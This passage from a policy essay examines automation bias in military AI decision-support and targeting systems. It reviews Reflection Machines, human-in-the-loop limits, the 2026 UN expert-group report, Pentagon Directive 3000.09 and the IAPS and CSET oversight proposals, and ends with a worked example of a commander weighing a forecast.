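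Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that software could do some of the challenging. Their "Reflection Machines" would ask operators why the system made a recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and what it might have missed. They argue that people are less likely to over-trust a machine that asks questions than one that gives answers. They accept that the machines would not suit decisions made in seconds, and that people may start answering the questions mechanically.

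### When a human in the loop is not enough

A human in the loop, a person who must approve the machine's proposals, can stop an error only with enough time, information and authority. Lavender's reviewers reportedly lacked the time. Reviewers at Minab, by some accounts, lacked current data, so more time with the same file would not have helped. An officer under standing orders to act on high-confidence forecasts lacks the authority to reject them.

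*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that software narrows the options before the human sees them. A commander who picks one of three plans has made a decision, but could not have picked a fourth that the system left out.

Holding people accountable may reduce over-trust, depending on what they must answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka's group in which participants who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Those who expected to answer only for how well they tracked a target, a separate task, did not improve. A general reminder of responsibility, like the one that failed in the hiring experiment, may be too weak, and accountability may not help officers who answer mainly for speed.

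### The trade-off between two errors

A measure that makes people more sceptical can prevent errors of commission but also increase algorithm aversion. Suppose officers accept 95% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and a new measure lowers those rates to 80% and 30%.

| Per 100 recommendations | If 10 are wrong | If 30 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones accepted, before and after | 6, then 3 | 18, then 9 |
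| Right ones rejected, before and after | 4.5, then 18 | 3.5, then 14 |
| How many times worse it must be to accept a wrong one than to reject a right one, for the measure to pay | 4.5 | 1.2 |

The same measure is much easier to justify when the system is often wrong. Extra scepticism is probably also worthwhile when choosing targets, because striking the wrong building usually does far more harm than postponing a strike on the right one. In a cockpit, however, rejecting a correct missile warning may kill the crew, while obeying a false one may only lose them some time.

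Some remedies may reduce both over-trust and the rejection of correct advice. Sources, contrary reports and an accurate track record, for example, can help people tell right advice from wrong. A general warning that the system makes mistakes doesn't help people identify which recommendations to reject, so they may reject correct ones too. Experiments that count only how often people catch wrong advice miss this effect and can make a remedy look better than it is.

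### What the rules say in late 2026

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, addresses automation bias through training. It says states should ensure that people who use or approve the use of military AI have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This is broad enough to include a commander who approves a plan based on an AI forecast. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't say what the training should contain.

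The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced a more detailed text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 draft says states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The provision does not specify the measures, though nearby clauses call for realistic testing and for training commanders and operators. An automatic UN transcript records a delegation supporting the draft's language on automation bias, so the provision seems to have remained in the draft into the final round of talks.

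The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the last week, the chair softened a paragraph because understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the new wording, states would instead ensure that the weapons' capabilities and limits, apparently, "can be understood". An army could meet that standard by issuing a clear manual, even if its officers never read it. France's delegate stressed that the text was not a treaty.

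The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty in 2027 on the basis of this text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also called for binding rules in *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the talks. But according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the CCW's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty at a conference in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

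Even a treaty based on this text would probably not cover planning software. The September report defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The people who might over-trust such a weapon are those who decide to launch it and set its limits. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition could also include analytical software that feeds an autonomous weapon through a network. But a forecast that leads a commander to order a march would still fall outside the definition. Such forecasts could be better addressed in a broader UN forum on military AI, which Vestner and Cleobury discuss in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

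The European Union's AI Act also names automation bias, but it exempts purely military systems. It requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to enable users to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this approach for neglecting how design and working conditions cause the bias. An army that relied only on awareness training would neglect the same causes.

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the war with Iran began, point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive could therefore cover a recommendation to strike that is part of a weapon system but not the same recommendation on a planner's screen.

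### Proposals for closing the gap

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force, and operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. They also propose more research on reliability and security, standards for buying such systems, and training in how the systems fail. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes adding after-action reports and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

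CSET proposes giving more of the work to commanders and their units. Commanders would decide in advance when, where and for what purposes their staffs may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations would take qualifying exams, units would undergo regular certification, and a Responsible AI Officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

The largest gap is that staffs seldom know how often a system's forecasts are wrong. CSET's incident records would help fill it, but they would have to include successful forecasts too so that the error rate could be calculated. Regular certification would be harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish to adopt new models within 30 days of release. If a new model arrives every 60 days and a unit needs 21 days to certify it, the unit will spend about a third of its time using either an older model or an uncertified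 one.

The IAPS proposals would do more to set a common minimum standard, but the evidence for some of them is weaker. Naming an accountable person may achieve little unless that person answers for accuracy and is free to say no. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. The record would help investigators, but a commander who reads it before deciding may find it persuasive for the wrong reasons. They ask that the record faithfully reflect how the system reached its answer, which is sensible but difficult to achieve.

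### Do checks surrender speed to the enemy?

The main objection to these proposals is that an enemy who skips the checks will act first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves acknowledge that faster decisions can give a decisive advantage against a strong opponent. A long review could get the defenders killed when seconds matter, as in missile defence.

Many checks need more people rather than more time, because reviewers can work in parallel. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If each target needed four ten-minute reviews, the work would take about 227 hours a day, or 29 people working eight-hour shifts. The Army's Maven exercises used a team of about 20 people. Adding the reviewers would more than double that team, but it would still be about one-fortieth the size of the Iraq War cell whose performance the original team matched. The reviewers would need training, and trained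 targeting staff are reportedly scarce.

Other checks can take place before the fighting, so they don't slow decisions during an attack. Commanders can choose which outputs a staff may act on at once, as CSET proposes, and officers can practise dealing with failures in peacetime.

Some delay will remain, particularly for mobile targets, and nobody knows how many battles would be lost because of it. But moving an army takes days, so an hour spent checking the forecast usually adds little to the total time. Mackiewicz would make human verification mandatory for lethal actions, but a rule limited to those actions would not cover an order to march.

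### The two fronts again

In the hypothetical case, the intelligence officers could write down where they expect the attack and why before they open the forecast. They would then have the patrol's report in mind when they saw the system's 95% chance of an attack in the north. The display would show that only 70% of such forecasts have come true and that this one did not use the patrol's report.

Suppose, as before, that sending the whole southern force north gives an 80% chance of success if the enemy attacks in the north and 10% if it attacks in the south, while leaving the force in place gives 55% in either case. Moving the force is then better if the chance of a northern attack is above about 64%.

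| What the commander takes into account | Chance of a northern attack | Chance of success if the force moves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The displayed 95% only | 95% | 76.5% | Move |
| The 70% track record | 70% | 59% | Move |
| The 70% track record and the patrol's report | 32% | 32% | Stay |
| A track record of 95% and the patrol's report | 79% | 65% | Move |

In this example, correcting the confidence figure changes the decision only if the staff also uses the patrol's report. The last row shows the danger of the opposite error, trusting the system too little. If the 95% figure were accurate, a commander who kept the force in the south because of the patrol's report would reduce the chance of success by about 10 percentage points.

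The staff can also send a drone to look at the river. Suppose this takes two hours and the attack is equally likely at any time in the next 72. For a force that must march for 48 hours, waiting for the drone lowers the chance of arriving before the attack from 33% to 31%. The commander can avoid that loss by having the troops prepare to march while the drone is in the air. The analyst who studies the drone's pictures should not know what the system has forecast.

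Meanwhile, one officer could argue from the enemy's point of view and ask whether the enemy wants the trucks in the north to be seen. If the drone finds nothing new and the commander keeps the force in the south, the enemy will still attack in the north about one time in three.
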